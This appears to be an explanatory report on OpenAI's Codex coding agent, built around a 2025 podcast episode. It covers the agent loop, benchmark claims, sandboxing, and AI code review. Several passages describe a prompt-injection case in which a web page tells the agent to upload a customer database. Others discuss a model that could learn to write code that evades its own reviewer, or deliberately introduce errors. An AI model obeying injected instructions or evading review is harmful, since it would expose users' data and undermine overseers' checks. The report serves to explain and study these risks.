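# Greg Brockman and Thibault Sottiaux on Codex: The OpenAI Podcast, Episode 6

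## The episode and the product it introduced

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. It takes an instruction in ordinary language, works through a programmer's files on its own and returns finished changes. The sixth episode of OpenAI's interview show, the OpenAI Podcast, is about Codex and came out on 15 September 2025. The episode, OpenAI's *The future of coding with AI* (2025), runs for about 50 minutes. Andrew Mayne hosts, and the guests are Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI, and Thibault Sottiaux, then the engineering lead for Codex.

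OpenAI publishes the show and bills it as conversations with "the people building with and working at OpenAI". On the day of the episode, the company also released GPT-5-Codex, a version of its general-purpose model GPT-5 with further training for programming, so Brockman and Sottiaux were presenting a product as well as explaining it. Their figures, such as Sottiaux's report that the new model had worked for up to seven hours on one task, should be read as the company's own claims about a product it had just put on sale.

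Brockman had been talking about Codex in public since 2021, when he was OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sottiaux was much less well known. In a later interview, Cerebral Valley's *OpenAI’s Codex Lets One Engineer Ship Like a Team of Ten*, he said he had worked at a supply-chain startup, then at Google, and then at its AI laboratory DeepMind, where he led the human data team for the Gemini models for a while. He joined OpenAI shortly before it released o1, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before it answers), and built tools for the company's researchers. Around the end of 2024, he said, he became "obsessed" with the idea that the models were no longer the bottleneck and the hard part was getting them safely into use. By the time of the interview, he had about 30 engineers, with research and product people in a single unit.

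The conversation runs roughly from past to future. In OpenAI's outline, it opens with GPT-3 and why coding became the company's deepest focus. At four minutes it turns to the "harness", the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working, and then to lessons from GitHub Copilot. The longest stretch, about eleven minutes, covers the move from terminal prototypes to "agentic software engineers". The next topics are AGENTS.md (a text file that tells coding agents how to work in a particular project), refactoring and code review. GPT-5-Codex shares a chapter of about five minutes with multi-agent systems. The last 15 minutes cover security, the outlook for 2030, the shortage of computing capacity and whether people should still learn to code.

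### From completing code to agentic coding

In this report, a model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and code to produce more of it by computing a likely continuation of the words it is given. Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, which also stores the history of changes to them. To change the project, someone submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes for colleagues to review before it joins the main code.

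Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. It can be simple tidying or an enormous job. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the release announcement for GPT-5-Codex, includes an example from Gitea, an open-source program for hosting repositories. The pull request changes 232 files and 3,541 lines to pass one variable through the application's logic.

A small job shows the difference between code completion and agentic coding. Suppose an online shop decides to stop charging for delivery on orders over $100. With code completion, the programmer finds the right file and types the first line of a function, say `def delivery_cost(order):`, and the model suggests the next few lines, which the programmer can accept or reject. The programmer still has to find where else the shop calculates delivery, check whether the tests pass, and work out what to do if they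 fail.

With agentic coding, the programmer writes one sentence asking for free delivery on orders over $100. The agent searches the repository, edits the delivery function and runs the tests. One fails because the invoice page has its own copy of the old rule. The agent reads the error message, changes the invoice code and reruns the tests. Once they pass, it opens a pull request.

An agent gets feedback, unlike a completion model, which produces its lines and stops whether or not they work. In Latent Space's *ChatGPT Codex*, an interview from May 2025, Alexander Embiricos of the Codex product team defined an agent as a reasoning model with tools, an environment to work in, guardrails and perhaps some training on specific tasks.

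Suggesting a line also requires a faster response than doing a whole job. A suggestion is useless if the programmer has already typed the line, which limits how large the model can be and how long it can take to answer. A programmer who has handed over a whole job can do something else while waiting.

### Codex from 2021 to September 2025

The episode begins with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and what the outline calls "the first sparks of AI coding". GPT-3 was a general text model that could also write short pieces of working code. OpenAI then trained a descendant of GPT-3 on ordinary language and billions of lines of public source code, and in August 2021 it offered that model to outside developers as Codex. TWIML AI's *Codex, OpenAI’s Automated Code Generation API with Greg Brockman* (2021), an interview from that month, is still about autocompletion and GitHub Copilot, the assistant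 that GitHub had built on the model to suggest code inside a programmer's editor.

Brockman's claims for the 2021 model were modest by later standards. Changelog's *OpenAI Codex translates english into code* reproduces his comment to The Verge that programming consists of thinking hard about a problem and mapping its small pieces onto existing code. Codex was good at the mapping, which he called "drudge work", while people still did the thinking. The 2025 agent does much of that thinking too, since it has to work out for itself which files matter and why a test fails.

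OpenAI retired the old model in 2023 and later reused its name for the agent, as The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Codex* noted when the agent appeared. The overlap is confusing enough that OpenAI added a note about the new product to its 2021 announcement, which Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI — as an Agent* (2025) quotes. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, Embiricos joked that at OpenAI "we like the naming to be as easy to follow as possible".

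The agent came from experiments in which OpenAI staff gave reasoning models access to a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. It was not a direct descendant of the 2021 model. Embiricos told Latent Space about a designer's demonstration of an internal tool, Scientist, that changed its own background color by editing its code while it was running. He was astonished at the time, but admitted that by May 2025 it would hardly impress anyone.

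According to Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, a recap published the day of the episode, the original internal harness was called 10X and ran in the terminal. Sottiaux, however, described two separate projects from early 2025 to Cerebral Valley and named neither. One was a terminal tool built on the reasoning model o3. It used hand-written rules to pick out relevant code, packed that code into the model's input and asked for a solution in one attempt. About 50 people used it immediately after its internal release. The other was a prototype that gathered its own context and worked in a virtual sandbox, an environment that limits what the software can reach. It grew to hundreds of users. OpenAI then merged the two into one team and one agent.

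The terminal tool was probably 10X, though Sottiaux doesn't say so. If it was, Latent Space was too generous in calling 10X an "agentic harness", because Sottiaux calls the terminal tool "not truly agentic". The actual agent came from the sandbox prototype.

The first public version, Codex CLI, came out in April 2025. It is an open-source command-line program that works on the programmer's own machine. The cloud version followed on 16 May, and OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) presented it as a research preview that could work on many tasks in parallel. It ran on codex-1, a variant of o3. In a safety document from the same day, OpenAI (2025) explained that it had trained codex-1 on real coding tasks by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, so that the model would keep running tests until they passed. Each agent worked in its own cloud container, a sealed-off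 virtual computer that was preloaded with the user's code and at first had no internet access.

Embiricos told Latent Space that the team built both because it wanted a bigger model to think for longer and do more without stopping for approval. That is risky on somebody's personal computer, so the obvious answer was to give the agent its own. His colleague Josh Ma had the more practical complaint that people had to wait for the command line to finish, and they wanted to run a task four or ten times in parallel. Ma described handing over a job, hearing nothing for 30 minutes and getting back code with tests, something he had not expected to work.

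Embiricos pointed out that code can pass a standard benchmark and still be unacceptable to colleagues because its style is wrong or its pull request description is too long. So the team also trained codex-1 to infer a project's style, write short descriptions and cite the log that shows whether a test passed. He compared the reasoning model before this training to a brilliant new graduate, and the training to the first few years in a job.

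Sottiaux later told Cerebral Valley that the cloud product was "very forward-looking". He said it turned a request into a pull request in one go, users couldn't interrupt it, and "we then pivoted a bit". He also counts the cloud product as the first version of Codex, although the command-line program had come out a month earlier.

OpenAI pivoted to putting Codex where programmers already work. It released an extension for code editors such as VS Code around the end of August, and Latent Space reported 800,000 installs after two and a half weeks. Sottiaux said one person had built the extension with many instances of Codex running in the background, and that more than 30 pull requests were merged on some days. OpenAI also connected Codex to GitHub, where it could review pull requests. At the start of September, OpenAI linked all these versions through a single ChatGPT account, so a job could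 move between the programmer's machine and the cloud.

OpenAI added GPT-5-Codex to this combined product on 15 September, as the default for cloud tasks and code review and an option for local work. OpenAI trained it on building projects from scratch, adding features and tests, debugging, large refactorings and reviews, and recommended it only for agentic coding. Subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans could use it when the episode came out, and developers who pay by usage got access on 23 September.

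### The 2025 goal and the competition

Brockman told Mayne that at the beginning of 2025 OpenAI set a company goal of "an agentic software engineer by the end of the ...". In the passage that Latent Space transcribed, he added that "figuring out exactly what that means and how to substantiate that" was part of the work. The company seems to have set the goal before it had a test for it, so it is hard to say whether or when OpenAI met it.

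There is good evidence that OpenAI had this goal before it released the product. In March 2025, before any version of the agent was public, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference about a coming "agentic software engineer", or A-SWE. *OpenAI Is Creating AI to Do ‘All the Things That Software Engineers …’* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the agent would build an app by itself, test it, look for bugs and write the documentation. *Meet Codex* (McKay) quotes Brockman as saying at the May launch that software engineering would look "fundamentally different" by the end of 2025. The September product did much of what Friar had described, but OpenAI still advised developers to review its work before putting it into use.

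OpenAI was also behind its rival Anthropic, which had released its own terminal-based coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Latent Space wrote of Anthropic's "uncontested dominance" in coding since the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and linked this to $5 billion in revenue, about a tenth of it from Claude Code, and a valuation of $183 billion. The newsletter speculated that this success had "ignited a fire" at OpenAI. It may have, but Claude Code itself can't have started it, since by Brockman's account the company goal was set before Claude Code's release. Anthropic's lead in models is a likelier cause.

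Business Ghana's *OpenAI upgrades Codex with a new version of GPT 5* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude Code, the editor Cursor and GitHub Copilot as the products that OpenAI wanted to catch, and puts Cursor's annual recurring revenue above $500 million. Copilot was originally built on OpenAI's 2021 model. Claude Code was still more popular than Codex when Palazzolo later reported, in *The Unintended Consequences of Codex’s Comeback*, that many developers were switching to Codex from Claude Code.

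The benchmark results on release day showed little sign of a comeback. GPT-5-Codex solved 74.5% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with tests to check the answers. OpenAI had earlier reported 74.9% for plain GPT-5, though on only 477 of the problems, because the rest would not run on its systems. Latent Space called that "kind of a wash". OpenAI said the new model did better than GPT-5, which may be true since the two scores cover different sets of problems, but any gain on this test was small. Latent Space's hosts, who had early access to GPT-5 and were plainly enthusiastic, attributed developers' growing enthusiasm for Codex to the range of places where people could now use it, and to a model that answered easy questions quickly and worked on hard ones for hours.

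## How the model and its harness carry out a long task

A language model only produces text. It can write the command to run a project's tests, but other software, which in Codex is the harness, has to run the command, collect the output and pass it back. A few months after the episode, Sottiaux told Software Engineering Daily that the model is like a brain and the harness is like the body it acts through. He added that the body also has to act safely, and wondered where the harness stops and the world begins.

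OpenAI fits the model and the harness to each other. Sottiaux said in the same interview that GPT-5-Codex would be "more at ease" than GPT-5 in the Codex harness, and his colleague Ed Bayes said that using OpenAI's models in another harness is a different experience. Willison (2026) later quoted an OpenAI employee who wrote that the company trains Codex models "in the presence of the harness", and called this the first such acknowledgment he had seen from an insider, though Sottiaux had already come very close to saying so. Codex is the model and harness together, so its score may not carry over when another company puts the same model in its own harness.

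### One refactoring, step by step

The online shop's rule for free delivery exists in two places, the delivery function and the invoice page. The programmer now asks Codex to keep it in one place without changing what any customer pays. This is a small refactoring, but a job that touches 232 files goes through the same steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes those steps for the command-line version of Codex, which Bolin works on at OpenAI. Some of the details are newer than the episode.

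The harness first assembles the prompt, which is everything the model will receive. The prompt contains a list of tools (a shell for running commands, a planner for keeping a task list, web search) and OpenAI's standing instructions for that model. It also describes which folders the agent may change and when the agent must ask for permission. The harness then adds the project's own instructions, the current folder and, last, the programmer's request.

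The project's instructions come from AGENTS.md. The shop's file might explain that prices are in cents, that `make test` runs the tests, and that nobody should edit the `generated` folder by hand. A new colleague would learn these things in the first week, but the agent starts every job without knowing them. As Latent Space noted in May 2025, a project can have several such files at different levels. The harness generally places the more specific instructions later in the prompt. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* presents this as a decision to have developers keep such knowledge beside their code rather than have OpenAI build it into the product.

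OpenAI said at launch that GPT-5-Codex followed AGENTS.md better than GPT-5, but gave no figure. The file is only text in a prompt, so it makes mistakes less likely but can't rule them out. If the `generated` folder must not change, denying the agent permission to write there is safer.

The model's reply to the prompt is either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. Here it is a request to search the repository for the word "delivery". The harness runs the search, adds the request and the result to the prompt, and sends the full prompt to the model again. The next replies are requests to open the invoice file, edit it and run the tests. One test fails because the new shared function returns dollars but the invoice page uses cents. The harness adds the error message to the prompt, and the model's next reply contains a correction. The loop ends when the model replies with a message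 for the user, perhaps that the rule is now in one function and all tests pass.

The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools. Nothing in the loop checks whether the job is done, and the last message may be a question or a wrong answer. The persistence that Sottiaux praised has to come from the model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), GPT-5-Codex had the same kind of training as codex-1 to keep running tests until they pass. If a model without that training gives up early, the same harness ends the loop there. The Codex team told Sequoia Capital in 2025 that its agent, which then worked for up to 30 minutes, sometimes abandoned a complex task with the message "sorry, I don't have enough time to do this".

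Long runs also get expensive, because each request to the model includes the whole history. Suppose every action adds 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes). After 100 actions, the prompt is 100,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) tokens in total, or just over five million. Doubling the number of actions would roughly quadruple that total.

OpenAI avoids most of the computation by caching. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, its servers reuse the earlier computation and process only the new text. Bolin recalls a bug in which Codex listed external tools in an inconsistent order, which was enough to prevent this reuse. To keep the beginning of the prompt unchanged when a setting changes during a job, Codex tries to add a note at the end and leave the outdated text where it is.

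### Where a long run goes wrong

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens for a request and its reply combined. An agent that makes hundreds of tool requests can fill it. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing the history with a shorter version so that it can continue. At first the user had to ask for this, and the model wrote a summary of the work so far. Later, Codex compacted automatically, using a special OpenAI service that returns a shortened, partly encrypted history.

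Anything the summary leaves out is gone from the model's input. In the shop, a summary might record that the invoice page is finished but omit why the agent left wholesale orders alone, and an hour later the agent changes those too by mistake. Sottiaux told Dev Interrupted in early 2026 that this had been one of the big problems of the previous year. Users complained that the agent lost track of earlier work, and hand-written rules for summarizing were very hard to get right. OpenAI then trained the model on the whole process, including compaction. He said the agent could now work across 20 context windows and that complaints had almost stopped, which is encouraging but isn't a measurement.

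A wrong assumption near the start can ruin a run even if the run never fills the context window. Suppose the model reads both copies of the delivery rule and treats them as identical, when the invoice page applies the $100 threshold before tax and the delivery function applies it after. Every later edit depends on that mistake, and the prompt fills up with steps that assume it is correct. Brockman recalled that when someone pointed out a mistake to GPT-3 or GPT-4, the model would argue that it had been right. He said, "We're so far past that being the core problem." Even if newer models accept correction, nobody is there to correct them during a long unattended run.

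The mistake may also be in the request. The Codex team found that people often couldn't specify a complex task precisely in advance, so it wanted the agent to propose a plan for approval first. Users could then correct a short plan instead of discarding a night's work.

An agent that works until the tests pass can miss errors that the tests don't check for. If the shop's tests only use orders of $50 and $150, the agent can change "over $100" to "$100 or more" and still pass all of them. The refactoring appears to have succeeded, but it has changed what the code does, and customers who spend exactly $100 no longer pay for delivery.

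In *#define AI Engineer*, a conversation published by AI Engineer (2025), Brockman advised building repositories from small, documented modules with strong tests that run quickly. He guessed that a model might run the tests 100 or 1,000 times as often as a person would, so slow tests become a serious problem. Small modules help because models were, at the time, less reliable at connecting deep ideas across a system. This advice isn't new to programmers, but they often skip it because they can remember the missing context.

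### Speed, intelligence and several versions of one agent

The episode's chapter on Copilot, which Podfriend lists as "Lessons from GitHub Copilot and latency tradeoffs", is about a different constraint: latency, the delay before an answer arrives. Copilot had to give up some intelligence to keep that delay short. In *Smarter, more efficient coding*, GitHub advertised a 13% cut in latency as one of the main attractions of a new Copilot model, but someone who has handed over an evening's refactoring wouldn't notice a cut of that size.

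A programmer will sit through a ten-second wait and can do something else during an hour-long one, but three minutes is too long to watch and too short to start other work. One product can't easily serve all of these cases, which is a good reason to offer the same agent in several places. The editor extension suits quick exchanges because Codex can use the open files and selected code, so the prompt can be short. The cloud version suits jobs that a person wants to hand over completely. Brockman told AI Engineer that he expected interactive coding to keep growing and autonomous work to eventually overtake it, so OpenAI had reason to build for both.

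The several products took a while to become one agent. Embiricos told Sequoia Capital in 2025 that the terminal and cloud versions were still "just distinct things". Chen (2026), in *Unlocking the Codex harness*, explained how OpenAI brought them together. Its engineers wanted the editor extension to reuse the terminal program's loop, so they put a common protocol between the harness and the user interface. In the cloud, the harness runs inside a container and saves its progress on a server, so closing the browser tab doesn't stop the job. In February 2026 the terminal version still used its own direct connection, and OpenAI was planning to move it to the shared one.

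GPT-5-Codex addresses the same trade-off within the model itself. With GPT-5, ChatGPT used a router, a program that chose between faster and slower models for each question. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils new model GPT-5-Codex optimized for agentic coding* reports that GPT-5-Codex has no router and can adjust its effort in the middle of a task. This is useful because difficulties often appear late, as when moving the delivery rule looks like five minutes' work until the model finds the wholesale prices.

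Sottiaux said that GPT-5-Codex "comes way faster at you" on simple tasks and has the "grit" to keep going on hard ones. OpenAI reported that, in the tenth of its employees' requests with the fewest generated tokens, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. In the tenth with the most, it spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing.

These figures support his description of how the model spends its effort, but they don't show whether it spends it well, because OpenAI sorted the requests by tokens generated rather than difficulty. A hard question that got a quick wrong answer would count as a light request. Some of the extra speed in the cloud came from OpenAI keeping containers ready for reuse, which cut the median completion time there by 90%, rather than from the model. A few months later, Sottiaux admitted to Dev Interrupted that the company was not yet at the frontier on speed.

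### What the coding scores measure

Latent Space saw a near-tie between GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex on SWE-bench Verified based on GPT-5's score of 74.9%, which covered only 477 of the 500 problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5 Codex designed for bug fixes and code generation* gives scores of 72.8% for GPT-5, apparently on all 500 problems, and 74.5% for GPT-5-Codex.

The two GPT-5 scores are consistent if the 23 restored problems were unusually hard for it. It solved about 357 of the 477 problems and about 364 of the 500, so it would have solved only seven of those 23. On all 500, GPT-5-Codex was ahead by 1.7 percentage points, or eight or nine problems. With 500 problems, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about two points. Latent Space was right that the result is nearly a tie, though its comparison slightly overstated GPT-5's performance.

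The difference on refactoring was much larger. GPT-5-Codex scored 51.3% and GPT-5 33.9% on OpenAI's own test, which uses tasks from large, established repositories in languages including Python, Go and OCaml. The new model still failed nearly half the time, but a 17-point gain is substantial, and this test is closer than SWE-bench to the work the guests described. However, the test is private. OpenAI published one example, the Gitea pull request, and did not give the number of tasks in its announcement. It also chose the test for a model it had trained on large refactorings.

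The system card addendum covers safety and has no coding scores, but it says the additional training data emphasized "human-like coding style to enhance usability". That emphasis may partly explain the model's small gain on SWE-bench, which doesn't score style.

### The seven-hour claim

Sottiaux said in the episode, "We've seen it work internally up to seven hours for very complex refactorings." He added that OpenAI had not seen other models do this. In its launch post, OpenAI gave the figure as "more than 7 hours" and wrote that the model had fixed failing tests and finished with a successful implementation. OpenAI did not publish the request, the repository or the finished code, and it did not report how many other long runs failed.

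Embiricos told Sequoia Capital that, the night before the May launch, an engineer gave Codex an animation bug that the team had been unable to fix for hours, and ran the same request four times. Three attempts failed and one fixed the bug. Anyone who heard only about the successful attempt would overestimate the agent's reliability.

Running time is also a poor guide to difficulty. If a project's tests take ten minutes and the agent runs them 40 times, the tests alone account for six hours and 40 minutes. A faster computer would shorten the run and make the same achievement sound smaller. The claim does indicate that an agent could keep making progress for most of a day, whereas a few months earlier the Codex team had been talking about 30 minutes. If the example is at all typical, that is a real advance.

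METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, instead measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. It gives agents tasks that such people have been timed completing, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes.

METR's estimate is consistent with Sottiaux's figure because METR's refers to how long a task takes a human, and his to how long the agent worked. An agent might finish a two-hour human task in ten minutes, or work on it for seven hours and fail. To compare his example with METR's estimate, we would need to know how long the refactoring would have taken a skilled programmer and how often GPT-5-Codex succeeded at jobs of that size. The closest figure OpenAI published for that success rate is the 51.3%.

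### Longer runs and simpler harnesses

OpenAI's later models went further in the same direction. Sottiaux told Software Engineering Daily that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could work for longer while using fewer tokens. GPT-5.2-Codex followed in December 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) says the model is better at long tasks because of compaction and also does better on refactorings and migrations.

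OpenAI's *Harness engineering* reports that single runs regularly spend "upwards of six hours" on one task. The number is lower than seven, but a claim about regular runs is stronger than one about a record. Besides ordinary tests, each agent in that project had its own copy of the application, with logs and performance measurements. When asked to make a service start in under 800 milliseconds, it could change the code, restart the service, measure again and repeat. When Latent Space interviewed OpenAI's Ryan Lopopolo about this way of working, "gnarly refactors" were still among the things that models struggled with.

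By early 2026 Sottiaux was arguing for removing parts of the harness. He told Dev Interrupted that a harness is like scaffolding, which builders remove once the structure can stand. A hand-written rule that helps today's model may restrict a better one and keep users from benefiting from its new abilities. OpenAI therefore tests a harness with a small model, a medium one and its best, to see whether results improve with the model. His main example was compaction, where training had replaced a large hand-written part of the harness.

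The argument is persuasive for OpenAI, which can decide to fix a weakness in the next model and wait three or six months, an advantage Sottiaux openly acknowledged. A company that rents the model can't retrain it in the same way, so if the agent keeps forgetting something this week, extra code in the harness may be the only remedy. Such a company could also stop building its own harness and use OpenAI's.

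OpenAI has made that easier. In April 2026 it added a harness and a sandbox to its developer toolkit (OpenAI, *The next evolution of the Agents SDK*, 2026). On 10 September it introduced the Agents API, a service in which OpenAI runs the Codex harness for other companies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), developers choose the model, the tools and the computer where the agent works, and pay only for the tokens and tools their agents use. The service handles compaction automatically. One customer, Ciridae, reported that its evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85, though OpenAI picked the testimonial and doesn't explain what the evaluation tested.

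The harness in this service is not obviously simpler than the one from 2025. It can search for tools when it needs them, combine several tool requests in a short program, and divide a job among subagents that each have their own context. Sottiaux could reasonably answer that these are general abilities, which become more useful as models improve, and that he only wanted to remove the workarounds. Either way, OpenAI now has to maintain the complexity. The company also says its infrastructure keeps agents running reliably for days but, as with the seven-hour figure, gives no success rate for the work they do.

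## Code review, permissions and human oversight

Nobody has to watch an agent that works for six or seven hours, which makes it both useful and risky. In September 2025, OpenAI addressed the risk by limiting what Codex could access, making it ask a person before taking risky actions, having a model review the finished code, and keeping people in charge overall. The limits and approvals were fairly ordinary security engineering, but the code reviewer was newer, and OpenAI has published much more evidence about it.

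### Limits and approvals

By default, Codex works in a sandbox with no network access, on the programmer's machine and in the cloud. OpenAI said at launch that this helps keep the agent from harming the computer and reduces the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Suppose the online shop's agent looks up an error message and finds a web page with instructions to upload the customer database. Without a network connection, the agent can't open the page. If the same instructions are in a file it already has, it still can't send the data anywhere.

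On the programmer's own machine, Codex had three approval modes. In the strictest, it could read files but needed permission to do more. In the middle one, it could work freely inside the project's folder but had to ask before going outside it. With full access, it could read files anywhere and run commands that use the network. Cloud users could limit Codex's network access to trusted sites.

Each extra permission makes the agent more useful but weakens the sandbox. If the shop's project needs a library that isn't installed, the agent can't download it without network access, so someone will eventually turn that access on.

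Approval only works if people understand what they're approving. In Every's *Transcript*, an interview from February 2026, Sottiaux said that OpenAI shouldn't put "this scary terminal command thing" in front of someone who isn't technical. Programmers, on the other hand, get bored, and after approving 40 harmless commands, few will read the 41st carefully. A sandbox applies the same limits to every command, so it is the better protection as long as commands can't escape it.

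### Supervising more work than people can check

Brockman said in the episode that OpenAI had been working since 2017 on how humans, or less sophisticated AIs, could supervise more powerful AIs and "be in the driver's seat", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI foresees millions of AI agents 'somewhere in the cloud'*.

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In a 2025 talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz, who works on code review at OpenAI, said that in programming it means people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. Otherwise people lose reliable control, a situation Trębacz called the "oh no zone". A model could then introduce a serious error, by accident or on purpose, but Trębacz was more scared by the prospect of agents writing so much code that people stop understanding what is going on.

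Business Insider doesn't say which research Brockman meant. The date fits a method that OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017, in which people choose the better of two attempts by a model and the model is trained on their choices. In 2018, OpenAI researchers proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who might not be able to settle it alone.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) is a more direct predecessor of the code reviewer. It started from a weakness of training on human ratings, that people can only reward good answers if they can recognize them. The researchers trained "critic" models to point out problems in code that other models had written. On code with naturally occurring model errors, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. Trębacz, who co-wrote the paper,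 later wrote that this work dealt with simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use.

### What the reviewer does

The more immediate reason the guests gave for building the reviewer was that Codex was producing more code and human review had become OpenAI's big bottleneck. In the passage that Latent Space transcribed, they described a tool that works out what a pull request is for, follows the code through its dependencies (the other code it relies on), and checks whether the change does what its author intended. It can also run the code and the tests.

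In the shop's refactoring, the agent changed "over $100" to "$100 or more" and all the tests passed. The new line looks reasonable by itself, but according to the pull request no customer will pay a different amount, and the old invoice code contains the old rule. A reviewer that compares the new line with the pull request and the old code can notice the problem and confirm it by running the code with an order of exactly $100.

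The guests said the tool had found problems that some of OpenAI's best reviewers would have needed hours to find. When it broke, people were upset because they felt they had lost a "safety net". Brockman added that even comments that weren't quite on target drew attention to something that mattered.

At launch, the tool reviewed the "vast majority" of OpenAI's pull requests and caught hundreds of issues a day. By the time of Trębacz's talk, it reviewed all of the company's pull requests. In October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

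OpenAI also had experienced engineers judge review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. They rated GPT-5-Codex's comments as less likely to be incorrect or unimportant than GPT-5's. These ratings are useful evidence, but Trębacz warned that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. Trębacz had more than once dismissed a comment on familiar code, then found after an hour's digging that "Codex was right and I was the fool". The ratings may therefore understate the reviewer's quality, or overstate it if a plausible but wrong comment can fool an engineer who has less than an hour to spend on it.

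### When a comment is worth making

A reviewer's recall is the share of real problems it finds, and its precision is the share of its comments that are correct. Telling GPT-5 to report everything raises recall and lowers precision, while asking only for serious bugs does the opposite. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), whose written account has the same title as the talk and lists Sottiaux as a co-author, gave up some recall for precision. They reasoned that developers bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, so it no longer protects anyone. Teams can adjust the balance with instructions in AGENTS.md.

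Most earlier code review tools gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code, which is the fastest way to get a review. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 the whole repository and let it run code, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

To decide whether a comment is worth a developer's time, the team used this expression:

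P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The comment about orders of exactly $100 might have a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, it would save a developer 120 minutes of complaints and repairs later. Checking it would take 10 minutes, and a false alarm would take another 20, because the developer may "fix" code that was fine. On average, the comment would save 0.5 × 120 − 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 minutes, so the reviewer should make it. With these times, it would be worth making at any probability above about 21%.

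A comment about a spelling mistake in the shop's internal notes might be 95% likely to be right. But if it takes one minute to check, saves one minute when right and wastes 20 when wrong, its expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 1 − 0.05 × 20, or about minus one minute, so the reviewer should leave it out.

If a leak of customers' addresses counts as 3,000 lost minutes, a warning about one breaks even at a 1% chance of being right. A reviewer that followed the rule literally could send 99 false warnings for every real one, and developers would soon stop reading them. The expression leaves out this loss of trust because it values each comment separately. The reviewer also has to guess every number in it.

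When OpenAI trains models to write code, it uses different automated checks from those that review developers' code. The training checks can be oversensitive because their false alarms don't waste developers' time, and they can use extra information about the task. The team expected that a single checker might fail at both jobs.

### Whether a model can review itself

In Codex, the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. If the model wrongly applies a tax rule to every order, it may write the mistake into the shop's code and then approve it for the same reason. Conor Bronsdon, a podcaster who has worked at several software companies, recommends in The Enterprise AI Show's *Stop Reading the Diffs* that a different model family do the review. He argues that this catches more bugs because different families miss different ones. That is one practitioner's opinion, but it makes sense.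 Trębacz raised a worse possibility, that a model could learn to write code that gets past its own reviewer.

OpenAI replies that checking code is easier than writing it, because a reviewer only has to find one mistake while the author has to avoid them all. A model may therefore catch in review what it missed while writing. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely in the cloud, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues admit that there is "no clean direct measurement" of whether the model avoids its own checks, but conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective".

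That conclusion is a little generous. The seven-point gap is in the direction we would expect if the objection were right, although developers may just care less about fixing code they didn't write. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on known problems in its own code, and the reviewer consistently found a larger share of them in human-written code than in Codex's. When the team gave the reviewer less time to think, its results also fell faster on Codex's code.

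A bigger limitation is that the test's known problems came from an earlier review model's comments, which people had then confirmed. A bug that both models overlook would never have got into the test, so the test can't detect the blind spots that critics worry about most. A more informative test would have people or another company's model review a sample of the pull requests that Codex had passed.

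Developers can also trust the reviewer too much. Trębacz was already seeing people treat a clean review as a sign that code was safe to deploy. More than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, but that figure doesn't account for problems the reviewer missed. OpenAI therefore also tracks how often merged code later needs a bug fix. It reports that this has become less common but doesn't say by how much.

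### From extra reviewer to compulsory check

In February 2026, after the reviewer was introduced, Sottiaux told Every that verification was still the obvious bottleneck. He said people on the team complained about having too much code to review, first from their own agents and then from their colleagues' agents. "You cannot delegate understanding," he said, but he hoped that faster models would help people follow the code.

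By September, Sottiaux was leaving more of the review work to AI. He told the Pragmatic Engineer podcast that every pull request at OpenAI now had to go through an AI security scan, which automatically blocked any it flagged. In *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*, a Chinese report on the interview, 龙 writes that Sottiaux also described the models as superhuman at reviewing code for both correctness and security. Sottiaux expected people to concentrate on what a change is for and whether it is worth making.

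A year earlier, OpenAI had recommended Codex as an additional reviewer and "not a replacement for human reviews". Sottiaux was now close to describing a replacement for human review of correctness and security. Making a scan compulsory stops hurried developers from ignoring correct warnings, but it doesn't help with bugs the scan misses. It also makes false alarms more disruptive, because developers can't ignore a block the way they can ignore a comment.

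In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said OpenAI had used its own model to optimize the design of a chip. With about a month left, the team could either study the model's changes or use the time to get more of them. It chose to get more and read them afterwards. Brockman thought this was acceptable because the engineers had set up the design so that they could verify it, but he also insisted that a human should understand the system and feel accountable for it. Most software is harder to verify. The shop, for example, has no complete definition of a correct invoice, only some tests and a few people who remember why wholesale orders are different.

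### The Hugging Face break-in

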